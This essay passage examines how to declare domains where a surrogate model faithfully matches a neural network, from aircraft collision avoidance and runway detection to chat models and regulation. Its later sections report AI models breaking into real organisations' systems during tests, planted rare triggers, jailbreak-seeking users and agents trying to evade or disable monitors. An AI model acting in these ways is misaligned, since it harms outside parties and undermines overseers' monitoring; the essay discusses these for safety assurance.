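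Keeping that loss small can require a large tree. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that VIPER's deep trees are not interpretable in the sense of letting a person work through the calculation unaided. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees are much smaller than those of an earlier method but do not offer the best available trade-off between size and performance. Software can still check a large tree, as with the largest exact trees that Vidal and colleagues built.

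For ACAS Xu, engineers can run a checkable model that matches the table exactly. Boniol and colleagues converted each table into a binary decision diagram, writing the grid position of an encounter as 30 binary digits. Like a decision tree, the diagram tests these digits in turn and branches on each value, but it merges branches that continue identically. Merging saves a lot of space because large regions of the table share the same advisory.

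Each of the five diagrams takes up 1.8 to 2.8 MB, and the program generated from them gave the table's advisory for every entry. On a desktop computer, a decision took an average of 0.45 microseconds, compared with 1.58 for the networks. Boniol and colleagues put the networks plus their fallback at 65 MB or more per table. That estimate comes from another study with one input fixed, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is large enough to weaken the case for the hybrid design in ACAS Xu. The diagram for the table with strong right as the previous advisory had almost 484,000 nodes, too many for anyone to read. Software can still use it to check a property on the whole table and, if the property fails, produce a specific encounter where it does.

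The diagrams store only the chosen advisory and discard the costs used to choose it. When there are several intruders, ACAS Xu combines the costs for all of them before choosing an advisory, so the diagrams cannot handle these encounters. The HCAS and VCAS hybrids also discard the costs, and the boxes of Damour and colleagues describe the position of only one intruder. The declared domain of all three designs must therefore require that only one other aircraft is nearby.

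## Vision-based landing and the question of who defines the domain

Collision-avoidance networks receive a few numbers, so engineers can write their domain as limits on distance, bearing and speed. A camera image may have millions of pixels, and nobody can list the combinations of pixel values that make up a normal approach to a runway. Engineers therefore describe the domain in terms of the outside world, then translate that description into conditions on images. In vision-based landing, a network finds the runway in pictures from a camera on the aircraft's nose. Work on this task shows how much the translation can lose and why it matters who defines the domain.

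### From driving conditions to images

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which an automated system is designed to work. The term comes from J3016, a standard for automated driving from the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE). A carmaker might, for example, limit a system to motorways in daylight without snow. EASA adapted the definition to cover a machine-learning component instead of the whole vehicle. Another driving standard, ISO 34503, distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, the real conditions the system may meet. Designers have to bring the two as close together as they can and ensure that the system switches off when conditions fall outside the ODD.

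Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, applied these ideas to landing. They start with a "landing approach cone", which extends from 3 to 0.08 nautical miles from the aiming point on the runway. Inside it, the descent angle is between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees, the aircraft is at most 4 degrees to either side of the centreline, and its pitch, roll and yaw stay within stated limits. The runway must also have the standard painted markings and be fully visible, and the aircraft must not be in the cone of a second runway. They added this last condition because a runway detector cannot determine which of two parallel runways the crew intends to use.

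Such conditions can overlap unexpectedly. For example, the visibility condition removes the last stretch of the cone. The aiming point lies 300 metres beyond the start of the runway, so an aircraft 0.08 nautical miles (about 150 metres) from it has already passed the near end of the runway, and its forward-facing camera cannot capture the whole runway.

Geometric conditions translate into image properties almost exactly. Standard formulas give the pixel position of each runway corner from the aircraft's position and attitude and the camera's focal length. An object of width W at distance d spans about F · W / d pixels, where F is the focal length in pixels. With F = 3,000, a runway 45 metres wide spans about 24 pixels at 3 nautical miles and about 240 pixels at 0.3 nautical miles.

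Weather limits are harder to translate into image properties. Cappi and colleagues propose measurable properties such as contrast and brightness, each with a range and a distribution that may differ between airports. But very different scenes can have the same contrast, because mist, a dirty lens, and pale concrete next to dry grass all lower it. An image can therefore meet the contrast limits in weather that breaks the system-level rule, or violate them on a clear day.

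Cappi and colleagues also sort the contents of an image by how much they should matter. The runway's outline and markings are essential, a control tower can support the identification, and vegetation or mountains should have no influence. If an explanation shows that the network relies on the colour of the surrounding land, they treat this as a bias to remove, for example by retraining. While the bias remains, tests of a surrogate have to vary that colour too, even though a pilot would not list it among the conditions for a safe landing.

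The available software also shaped the domain. Cappi and colleagues restricted the operational design domain to clear daylight because they made their training images with Google Earth Studio, which could not simulate bad weather or realistic night scenes. The restriction was not based on whether aircraft need to land in rain, and it became unnecessary when they later added Microsoft Flight Simulator.

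### Where the boundaries part

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) found that only 7,868 of this dataset's 12,212 training images, about 64%, were inside the cone. Cappi and colleagues had checked that the training positions span the whole cone, but this does not rule out having many positions outside it.

Dario and colleagues distinguish the operational design domain from the training distribution and from the model scope, which is the set of inputs on which a particular network is correct. They built a runtime monitor for each:

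- The domain monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude, which other sensors would supply, with the limits of the cone.
- The out-of-distribution detector measures an image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its pixel values are) and amount of edges. It rejects the image if any of the four is extreme by the standards of the training set.
- The model-scope monitor looks at the network's internal values for each detection and compares them with the values seen in correct detections.

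They removed the training images outside the cone, trained a small runway detector on most of the rest, and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway, drew a false box or placed its box too inaccurately. The last column follows from their figures:

| Monitor | Errors accepted (share of all images) | Correct results rejected (share of all images) | Error rate among accepted images |
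|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Domain | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

The three monitors together stopped about half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images, including 39% of those the network got right. Rejecting 41% at random would have left errors on 12.0% of images, compared with 10.5% for the monitors.

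The domain monitor's result shows that the system-level boundary, the cone, hardly separates the images this network handles well from those it doesn't. The detector was wrong on about 22% of the images outside the cone and 20% of those inside it, even though it had trained only on images from inside. The cone is still a sensible limit on where the aircraft may use the system.

Dario and colleagues then altered the test images with blur, fog, noise and excess brightness. The domain monitor could not detect these changes because the aircraft's position and attitude had not changed. Fog breaks the clear-weather rule, but the dataset has no weather records for a monitor to check. If a surrogate's declared domain were the cone alone, a foggy image taken inside it would count as covered, even if nobody had tested the surrogate in fog.

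The out-of-distribution detector caught every error under the strongest noise because it rejected every image. In the heaviest fog, the network's error rate rose from 20% to 29%, and the detector rejected 95% of images. The detector largely missed frosted blur. At medium strength, this blur nearly doubled the error rate, to 39%, but the detector rejected 19% of images, the same share as without blur. Its four statistics evidently changed too little to reveal the problem.

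The model-scope monitor did worst when the network failed most often. Under the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images, but the monitor caught errors on less than 5% of all images. One likely reason is that the monitor examines the network's detections, so it has nothing to examine when the network fails to detect a runway.

The detector was a small model and the monitors were simple, so better ones may achieve more. Dario and colleagues meant the experiment as an illustration, and they say false alarms are still too frequent for safety-critical systems.

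None of these monitors checks whether a surrogate agrees with the network. The two models can disagree on an input that passes all three monitors, and they can agree on one that the model-scope monitor rightly rejects. A team could avoid part of the problem by declaring D to be the inputs that a given monitor accepts, then testing the surrogate on a sample of them. Software could then check exactly whether an input belongs to D. But the domain would be a list of limits on brightness or entropy, which a pilot or regulator could hardly compare with the conditions of a flight.

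### Who could set the boundary

System engineers and regulators can define the domain from the system's intended use. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, do this for a self-parking car. They take a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, trace the events that could lead to it, and turn the conditions behind those events into limits on rain, fog, lighting and speed. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, likewise derives the performance a network needs from the aircraft's safety target. A domain chosen this way is independent of the surrogate, unlike the boxes that Ecertify fits. It is also these engineers' job to know what the system must handle.

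However, the error rates inside and outside the cone show that intended use does not indicate where a network or its surrogate stops working. Experts also cannot name every relevant condition. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance therefore refine their limits with decision trees trained on simulated drives, but some of the learned rules are puzzling, and an engineer would want an explanation before accepting them. For example, when the sun angle is low, one rule puts vehicle lighting of up to 60.48 lux inside the domain and brighter lighting outside it.

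Model developers can describe the domain in terms of the inputs the network receives. They know which data they trained it on, and it is more likely to work on similar inputs. But training data reflect what developers could collect or generate, as the clear-weather restriction shows, and they are a poor guide to a surrogate's fidelity to the network. Friedman and colleagues' four-dimensional surrogate failed on fresh samples from the training distribution, while their one-hot surrogate matched the network on structures absent from the training data.

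Surrogate builders know which inputs have been used to compare the surrogate with the network, and a claim about other inputs needs further justification. But they can choose inputs on which the surrogate succeeds, and even an honest choice may be as narrow as the image balls of Hadad and colleagues.

Operators see the actual inputs, so only they can measure coverage. They may also be the first to notice an airport with unusual markings or a camera that has begun to blur. But if the domain were defined by whatever operators do, any practice would become acceptable once it was common. Operators also have to deal with false alarms, and an airline whose monitors reject 39% of good images has a strong reason to ask for wider limits.

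These arguments support dividing the work. System engineers, with the regulator's approval, should set the required domain before anyone tests the surrogate. Surrogate builders should then declare the part of that domain where they have evidence that the surrogate agrees with the network. The rest needs other evidence or a fallback like the one in ACAS Xu. Operators can measure how many inputs fall outside the declared part, and developers have to say what data they used and when the network changes.

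### Operating conditions derived from data

Experts may be unable to describe the conditions in which a complex system works, particularly how one condition limits another. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose building the domain from recorded conditions instead. Each record is a point x whose coordinates are parameters such as altitude and speed. The method gives every recorded point xᵢ a kernel, a function that equals 1 at that point and falls towards 0 with distance:

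αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ · Σₖ (xₖ − xᵢₖ)² / vᵢₖ).

The sum runs over the parameters k, and vᵢₖ sets how far the kernel extends along parameter k. A combined score then measures how well the records as a whole support a new condition:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)).

If two records give a new point 0.6 and 0.5 and all the others give 0, its score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The point belongs to the domain if its score reaches a threshold ζ.

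Choosing every vᵢₖ by hand would be impossible with hundreds of thousands of records, so the method calculates them from the spacing of the data. Let m be the median distance from a record to its nearest neighbour, and dᵢₖ the gap between record i and its nearest neighbour along parameter k. Then

vᵢₖ = (κ − λ) · exp(−dᵢₖ / m) + λ, with κ = m² · ln N.

The constant λ, a tiny fraction of κ, prevents numerical problems. A record in a crowded region gets a kernel up to √(ln N) median gaps wide, about 3.7 gaps for 622,110 records, while an isolated record gets a much narrower one.

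Christensen and colleagues use held-back records to set the threshold ζ so that a new record has at most a stated chance, such as 10%, of being wrongly excluded. This guarantee requires new records to come from the same process as the old ones. If engineers also have points known to be outside the domain, the algorithm repeatedly shrinks the kernel that contributes most to the worst violation until every such point scores below a chosen limit.

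Christensen and colleagues tested the method on VCAS and HCAS, two simplified collision-avoidance systems whose true domains they knew. They used 622,110 observed states for VCAS and 385,925 for HCAS, and checked a million new points for each. Half of these points came from the whole parameter range, widened by a tenth, and half from the neighbourhood of observed states. At the threshold for 10% wrong exclusion, more than 99% of the points that the method accepted were inside the true domain. But it accepted only 59% of the test points inside the VCAS domain and 46% of those inside the HCAS domain, because large parts of both domains contained no observed states.

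In another test, they removed all VCAS records from one region and measured how often a domain built from the rest wrongly included points there. The convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the remaining data, included 55% of those points. The kernel method included 4.2%, or 0.55% when it was also given points from the region labeled as outside the domain.

The method therefore describes where the data lie much better than a convex hull does, but it doesn't determine what the domain should include. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the domain includes unsafe conditions that appear in the records and excludes valid conditions that don't. The treatment of isolated records makes this worse for emergencies. An engine failure at low altitude might appear only once, and the method would give that record one of the narrowest kernels. Expert judgement also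 shaped the test before the method ran, because the team used parameter ranges required for safe operation in preparing the VCAS and HCAS data.

Recorded data can still help correct the experts' definition of the domain. A cluster of records outside the required domain is evidence that people use the system in ways nobody planned for, and a large empty area inside the domain shows where a surrogate needs purpose-built tests. In both cases, somebody has to decide whether the system should handle those conditions.

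### Four changes after release

A domain that was right at release can become outdated in several ways, which have different effects on a claim that the surrogate matches the network:

| Change | Effect on the claim | Who can detect it | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| New mix of inputs inside the domain | A proof for every input still holds, but a measured rate does not | Operator, from records of inputs | Surrogate builder recalculates the rate |
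| Inputs outside the domain | Still true, but does not apply to them | Runtime monitor, run by the operator | Operator uses the fallback, then engineers review the domain |
| Changed link between inputs and correct answers | Still true, but the network may now be unsafe | Operator or regulator, from outcomes | System engineers and model developer |
| Retrained network | Void until somebody checks it again | Model developer | Surrogate builder tests or proves it again |

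Suppose that 90% of landings are in clear air and 10% in light haze, both inside the domain. If the surrogate and the network disagree on 0.01% of clear images and 0.3% of hazy ones, the overall disagreement rate is 0.039%. If half of the landings are in haze the next winter, the rate rises to 0.155%, although neither model has changed. Pai describes the same effect for the network's own errors. A network that no longer learns always gives the same answer to the same input, so its probability of failure is the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong.

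Surrogate builders can prepare for a new mix of inputs by reporting a rate for each recognisable group. An operator who knows each group's new share can then recalculate the overall rate, provided the inputs within each group are still of the same kind. The worst-case bound from total variation distance uses no information about the groups, so in this example it would allow the rate to rise by as much as 40 percentage points.

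Different people are responsible for the immediate and later responses to an input from outside the domain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a car developed for Europe that encounters a Chinese traffic sign. The car needs a safe response at once, and only the operator's system can provide it. The system engineers decide whether to add Chinese signs to the domain, which would require new tests of both the network and the surrogate. Hodge and colleagues recommend writing, before deployment, an update strategy that states the immediate action for each alert, how to assess its impact and how to correct the cause.

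A change in how inputs relate to correct answers is the hardest of these changes to notice. The insurer's network from the beginning predicts $9,000 for a customer, and its surrogate predicts $8,800. If hospital prices rise by a fifth, the customer's age and smoking habits stay the same, so both predictions do too. The surrogate is as faithful as before, but both predictions are now too low. Neither monitoring the inputs nor comparing the two models would detect this. The change shows up only in outcomes, here the customer's bills, which may arrive months later. The definition of "unsafe" in the risk bound has changed, so engineers have to repeat the analysis of the surrogate's outputs, even though the evidence that the two models agree is still valid.

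Retraining can leave the domain and the correct answers unchanged, but it replaces the network that the surrogate was compared with. Even a formal proof no longer applies, because it was about the old network's parameters. The model-scope monitor also needs refitting, since Dario and colleagues point out that each network has its own scope.

The old evidence is still useful if the developer can bound the effect of retraining. For every input in D,

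|new network − surrogate| ≤ |new network − old network| + |old network − surrogate|.

If the surrogate matched the old network to within 0.5 on D, and the developer proves that retraining changed no output in D by more than 0.3, then the surrogate matches the new network to within 0.8 on D. Without such a proof, the builder has to repeat the tests. An operator who runs the network on its own computers can check whether the file has changed. An operator who uses it over the internet depends on the developer to report changes, although rerunning a fixed set of inputs would reveal some of them.

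### A precedent from chemistry

Regulators of chemicals already require a declared domain for quantitative structure-activity relationships (QSARs), which are models that predict properties such as toxicity from a substance's structure. The OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004) list five things a model should have: a defined property to predict, an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability, suitable measures of performance and, if possible, an explanation of the mechanism. The stated reason for the domain is that these models simplify chemistry and can make reliable predictions only for some structures, physical properties and mechanisms of action. The COM, a committee that advises the UK government, reports in its *Guidance on the use of QSAR models to predict genotoxicity* that the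 European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) recommends following these principles under REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals.

The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) divides the work among three parties. The developer defines the domain and reports how well the model performs inside it. The user, for example a company that wants to register a substance, reports the prediction and documents whether the substance falls inside the domain. The regulator then assesses both the model and the individual prediction, because even a valid model can give unacceptable predictions. ECHA tells companies that they need not submit the regulator's checklists.

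If a substance is clearly outside the domain, the regulator should normally disregard the prediction. An exception needs a good reason, such as when the regulator still needs a number but a laboratory test is technically impossible. If a substance is near the boundary, the regulator examines more closely how reliable the prediction is, including how well the model performs on similar substances.

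Several of these rules would suit surrogates of neural networks. The OECD framework notes that developers can generally improve a model's performance figures by narrowing its domain, and it leaves the regulator to judge whether the result is fit for purpose. Approval for one regulatory purpose does not carry over to another. When an assessor has a different version of the model from the one under assessment, the framework calls for investigating any differences in the outputs. Many programs report automatically whether a substance is in the domain, but somebody must be able to verify that report independently.

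The comparison with QSARs is limited because a QSAR's domain is where its predictions about the world are reliable, while a surrogate can match its network throughout its domain and still be wrong if the network is wrong. A regulator can also examine a report on one substance before anyone relies on the prediction. A landing system processes a stream of images during the approach, so each input has to be checked automatically, and the safety argument has to account for the monitor's missed errors and false alarms.

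## General-purpose language models with open-ended inputs

Engineers of a landing system know roughly what its pictures of runways will show, but the developers of a chat model don't know what people will type. Users ask for poems, tax advice, translations and code. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible 20-token messages. Gross and colleagues could run their small transformers on every possible input because there were only 16.8 million.

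Some users of a chat model search for messages that get around its safeguards. Camera images are as numerous as chat messages, but nobody on a normal approach is searching for one that the runway detector misreads. A disagreement rate of 0.03% does not protect against a user who has found one disagreement input, because that user can send it every time. Only a claim about every input in the domain would hold against such a user, and verifiers cannot yet prove such claims for large transformers.

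Declaring a domain is harder still for a model that browses the web or runs programs, usually called an agent. Much of an agent's input comes from its surroundings, and its actions change what it reads next, so the domain has to cover whole sequences of steps. If a surrogate and an agent disagree on 0.1% of steps, and each disagreement is independent of the others, the chance of at least one disagreement in 500 steps is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. After the first disagreement, the surrogate's predictions may be about a situation that the agent is not in.

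OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a gap between tests and use. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, the company saw failures that its existing tests had missed. It paused access, then built new tests from those failures. OpenAI concluded that a test is most useful when it reflects the "distribution and horizon length of trajectories during real deployment". Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports a similar argument from Anthropic, that single-prompt tests may miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops. If a surrogate is tested on single prompts, its domain is single prompts, even if users hold long conversations with the model.

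### Scopes that software can check

Developers can still restrict a claim about a surrogate in several ways:

| Scope | Example | Can software check membership? | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Yes-or-no questions about a supplied passage | Exactly if users fill in a fixed form; otherwise with a classifier that makes mistakes | Requests that disguise their purpose |
| Language | English | Fairly reliably for long, plain text; less so for short, mixed or scrambled text | Subject and intent |
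| User group | Staff of one hospital | Yes, through accounts, unless somebody shares or steals one | Whatever these users type or paste |
| Tool access | No internet, no running of code | Yes, with controls outside the model, if engineers have tested them | What the permitted tools return |
| Monitored deployment | All traffic that a logging system records | Yes, from the logs | Whether the surrogate agrees with the model on that traffic |

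The easiest scopes to check restrict the text least. A program can confirm that a message came from a nurse's account without interpreting the message, but the nurse may have pasted in an email that an attacker wrote. Task and language are more closely related to how well the surrogate agrees with the model. In the code-completion experiments by Friedman and colleagues, for example, agreement was lower on programming languages absent from the training data. But when users write freely, somebody has to build a classifier to decide which task a message belongs to.

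Suppose that 10% of messages fall outside the declared task, and that the classifier wrongly accepts 5% of those and wrongly rejects 2% of the messages inside it. The classifier then accepts 88.7% of all messages, and about 0.56% of the accepted messages are outside the domain. In ACAS Xu, the corresponding error was close to zero because the check compared a few numbers with stored limits. Here the error is large enough to need its own term in the risk bound. The 5% is also an average over ordinary users, and an attacker who can try many phrasings will keep the ones the classifier accepts.

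Limits on tools are easy to declare, but the real system has to match the declaration. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into three real organisations' systems during tests. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left internet access on.

Restricting a claim to monitored deployment lets the operator measure coverage and collect real inputs for retesting the surrogate, but it does not make the surrogate more likely to agree with the model. A team could combine several restrictions, for instance by limiting the claim to English questions from hospital staff, answered without tools, in a deployment that keeps logs, although each restriction reduces coverage.

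### Rare triggers

A critic can object that limiting a faithfulness claim to a declared domain leaves out the most important inputs. A model may behave well on all ordinary inputs but dangerously when a message contains one unusual phrase. Someone may have planted this behaviour by tampering with the training data, or the model may have learned it by accident. A domain based on ordinary use would exclude messages containing the phrase, so the claim about the surrogate would be true but would not cover the dangerous behaviour.

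This objection applies especially to surrogates because the usual way of building them tends to remove rare behaviour. If a feature is active on one token in ten million, leaving it out of a transcoder hardly changes the average reconstruction error, while including it uses up one of the transcoder's features that could have reduced the error elsewhere. The surrogate may then look safe because it lacks the dangerous part of the model.

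An unqualified faithfulness claim rests on the same tests as a claim limited to a declared input domain. Suppose the trigger appears in one message in ten million, and a team compares the surrogate with the model on a million messages. The chance that the sample contains the trigger is about 9.5%. If the team finds no disagreement, it can write "the surrogate is faithful to the model" or "the surrogate agreed with the model on a million messages sampled from March's traffic". The evidence about the trigger is equally poor in both cases, but a reviewer can see what the team did not test, and ask for other evidence, only if the claim mentions March's traffic.

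This reply defends the scoped wording but does not help find the trigger, which may even be inside the declared domain. If D is the set of all coding requests in English, it includes coding requests that contain the trigger phrase, so a claim of agreement on every member is false. If D is the distribution of March's messages, the measured rate is still correct for March, but it stops applying once somebody sends the phrase on purpose. Excluding "inputs with a trigger" from D would not help, because no monitor can check for an unknown phrase.

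Claims about a model's mechanism need a scope too. Defenders of unqualified claims might answer that understanding a mechanism can reveal behaviour that no test has produced. This may be the best hope for finding planted triggers, and Shakhovska and colleagues called for access to a model's internals for this reason. But researchers also gather mechanistic evidence on particular inputs, and current methods leave much of the computation unexplained, as in the circuit-tracing graph of the scrambled malware request. The scope should therefore include the components the researchers examined and the share of the computation they could not explain.

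### Open models in place of closed ones

Developers keep the parameters of many widely used models secret, so outsiders often can't search those models' internals for such behaviour. They can study an open model instead and hope that the findings carry over. The open model is then a surrogate in a looser sense, because researchers can look inside it but it is no simpler than the closed model.

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured how well this works for eleven models from four families. Anyone can download the Llama and Qwen models, but outsiders can only query GPT and Gemini. The main test used 3,270 prompts from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each prompt, they used the few probabilities that some developers reveal to calculate a model's log-odds, ln P(true) − ln P(false).

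They compared models on prediction fidelity and attribution fidelity. Prediction fidelity is the squared correlation, r², between two models' log-odds over all the prompts. For attribution fidelity, they deleted one sentence of a prompt at a time and recorded the change in log-odds. If a model gives "true" a probability of 0.8 and "false" 0.1, its log-odds are 2.08. If deleting a sentence changes the probabilities to 0.5 and 0.4, the log-odds fall to 0.22, so that sentence contributed 1.86. Attribution fidelity is the r² between two models' contributions over all 27,516 deletions.

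Between open and closed models, median prediction fidelity was 0.669 and median attribution fidelity was 0.404. The best pair reached 0.845 on predictions, but no pair exceeded 0.555 on attributions. (The closed group appears to include three Llama models that were too large for the experimenters to run themselves, so these figures don't cover only models with undisclosed weights.) Random variation does not explain the low attribution scores, since repeating the measurements gave an r² of at least 0.913 and shuffling the attributions gave 0.175. Across all model pairs, deleting single words instead of sentences reduced median attribution fidelity from 0.451 to 0.168, while prediction fidelity stayed at about 0.72.

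An earlier abstract of *Surrogate Fidelity* concluded that prediction fidelity "substantially overstates" agreement on what drives the answers. The full paper is more cautious, because the gap depends on which prompts the experimenters pool together:

| Prompts compared | Median prediction fidelity | Median attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
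| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Two competent models usually give high log-odds when the answer is "true" and low log-odds when it is "false". Their log-odds are therefore strongly correlated over all prompts, even if the models differ in how confident they are about each one. This effect doesn't raise the correlation between their attributions, because each attribution is a difference between two log-odds for the same question. Among prompts with the same answer, the gap between the log-odds and attribution correlations almost disappears. Further restricting the comparison to prompts that both models get right reverses the gap, but it also leaves only a narrow range of log-odds, which by itself tends to lower their correlation.

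The abstract also called agreement on predictions "necessary" for transferring mechanistic findings to a closed model. The last two rows of the table make this doubtful if prediction fidelity is the measure, because two models can agree moderately well on which sentences matter while their degrees of confidence are only weakly related.

Similarity between the models' internals was an even worse guide to whether they used the same evidence. Among the open models, the median r² between two models' attention to the different parts of a prompt was 0.904, but one model's attention explained almost none of the variation in another's attributions (median r² of 0.002). Chlenski and colleagues found that a deletion changed two models' internal states by similar amounts but in different directions relative to the answer.

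The averages also don't show that the method works fairly well on some prompts. Qwen 2.5-14B, the best open surrogate for GPT-4o, identified GPT-4o's most influential passage sentence 82% of the time in the third of prompts where a single sentence supported the answer most strongly. On those prompts, a simple method based on shared words scored 63%, and chance was 29%. On the other prompts, Qwen's score was only 47%. The support score seems to come from the open model. If so, anyone can check whether a prompt belongs to this domain without access to the closed model. Selecting prompts by the open model's confidence did not improve the results for any of the twelve pairs tested.

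A claim about a surrogate has to specify the kind of agreement as well as the inputs. "Qwen matches GPT-4o on BoolQ" could mean that the two models agree on the answer, the log-odds, the most influential sentence or the internal steps, and agreement on one of these may be weak evidence of agreement on another. Even an r² of 1 between the models' log-odds does not show that they agree to within a given tolerance, because r² would also be 1 if one model's log-odds were always twice the other's.

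These results cover tasks with a fixed set of answers, and Chlenski and colleagues leave open-ended writing for later work. They also had to exclude the Claude and GPT-5 families because the developers don't reveal probabilities to users. Outsiders therefore cannot measure even prediction fidelity this way for those models.

### The scope that developers state

Developers can examine their own models directly, so their wording determines what outsiders can conclude from the results. In August 2026, OpenAI described a monitoring system in which classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). OpenAI required this monitoring for "all RL training and evaluations involving tools for models of Sol capability or higher".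 RL is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its actions, and Sol is an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI later extended the requirement to all use of its newer Astra model with tools.

This scope is well defined, and the company can check it from its records, but it describes only where the classifiers run. A classifier can inspect every token and still miss a dangerous action. To use it in a safety argument, an engineer would need to know how often it misses dangerous actions and raises false alarms on stated inputs, as with the landing system's monitors. According to Business Standard, OpenAI said in October that it tests its monitoring systems on recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by AI agents to evade or disable them. Results from such tests apply to incidents like those tested.

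In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that the company now monitors its frontier models in "most internal and external deployment settings, including all internal deployments that use tools". An outsider can tell from this that internal use with tools is monitored, but not which other settings are. For example, a customer who builds a product on the model cannot determine whether OpenAI monitors the model's use in that product.

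System cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's tests, need the same precision. If a developer wrote, "Interpretability analysis found no sign of deception," a reader could not tell how many conversations had been examined or whether they involved tools. A more useful version would be: "Our deception classifier flagged none of 2,000 English test conversations without tools. It detects 90% of the deceptive answers in our reference set." This version makes the model look less safe, although the evidence may be the same. It also lets a reviewer see that the 90% depends on the kinds of deception in the reference set.

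### Safety cases for training runs

Safety cases for AI usually concern whether a system is safe to deploy "in a given environment", as Anthropic put it in 2024. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, extends the idea to training and argues that developers should have to prepare structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

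The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* notes OpenAI's caveat that the proposed guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. A surrogate that supported such a case would need to agree with the model on the inputs the model receives in training environments. Evidence of that agreement would not extend to customers' messages without further tests. The model also changes throughout training, so a comparison with one saved version soon goes out of date.

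The guidelines ask for three kinds of technical safeguard. Developers should reduce misaligned behaviour by correcting training tasks that reward cheating and tracking whether the model recognises when it is being tested. They should contain the model by using versions saved during training to attack their own sandboxes, the isolated environments in which it runs, and closing any gaps. They should also monitor the model's actions continuously and store the transcripts so that nobody can alter them.

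卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes how the company would review such a case. Someone outside the team that wrote the case prepares a dissenting report, looking for flaws in its argument and estimating the risk independently. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case, the company has to activate a plan for pausing all affected training.

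These procedures suit claims about surrogates. The dissenting reviewer could look for inputs missing from the declared domain, and a newly found input on which the surrogate and the network disagree could trigger the plan for a pause. But surrogates do not appear in either news account among the evidence the guidelines require. The closest element is the investigation after a serious incident, in which researchers change or repeat parts of the training to find what caused the behaviour.

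The rare-trigger objection also applies to the monitoring requirement. According to 卜, OpenAI wants the monitor to have high recall (the share of dangerous actions it catches) for known types of misaligned behaviour. Nobody can measure recall for a type that has not yet appeared. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the proposal but has a related worry about its reliance on listing risks one by one. He doubts that following all of the guidelines would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He would also count an attempt at a forbidden action as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it, which would give engineers more failures to learn from, including cases in which a surrogate had predicted no such attempt.

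By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before external release. These reviews are natural points to recheck a surrogate's domain, because the users, tools and task length can all change between stages.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes legal duties, unlike OpenAI's guidelines, which the company can revise at any time. For AI systems, the Act relies on something close to a declared domain, called the "intended purpose". This is the use the provider intends for the system, including "the specific context and conditions of use". The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work.

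For high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, the Act requires the provider to supply instructions for use that state the intended purpose, the level of accuracy that tests support, and foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. The deployer must follow the instructions and monitor the system. A deployer that controls the input data must also ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. This resembles the division of work suggested for landing systems.

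A substantial modification is a change after release that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. It requires a new assessment. A deployer that makes such a change to a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties, as long as the system remains high-risk. A company that adapts a general-purpose chatbot to a high-risk use, such as ranking applicants, also becomes a provider.

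The high-risk duties do not apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

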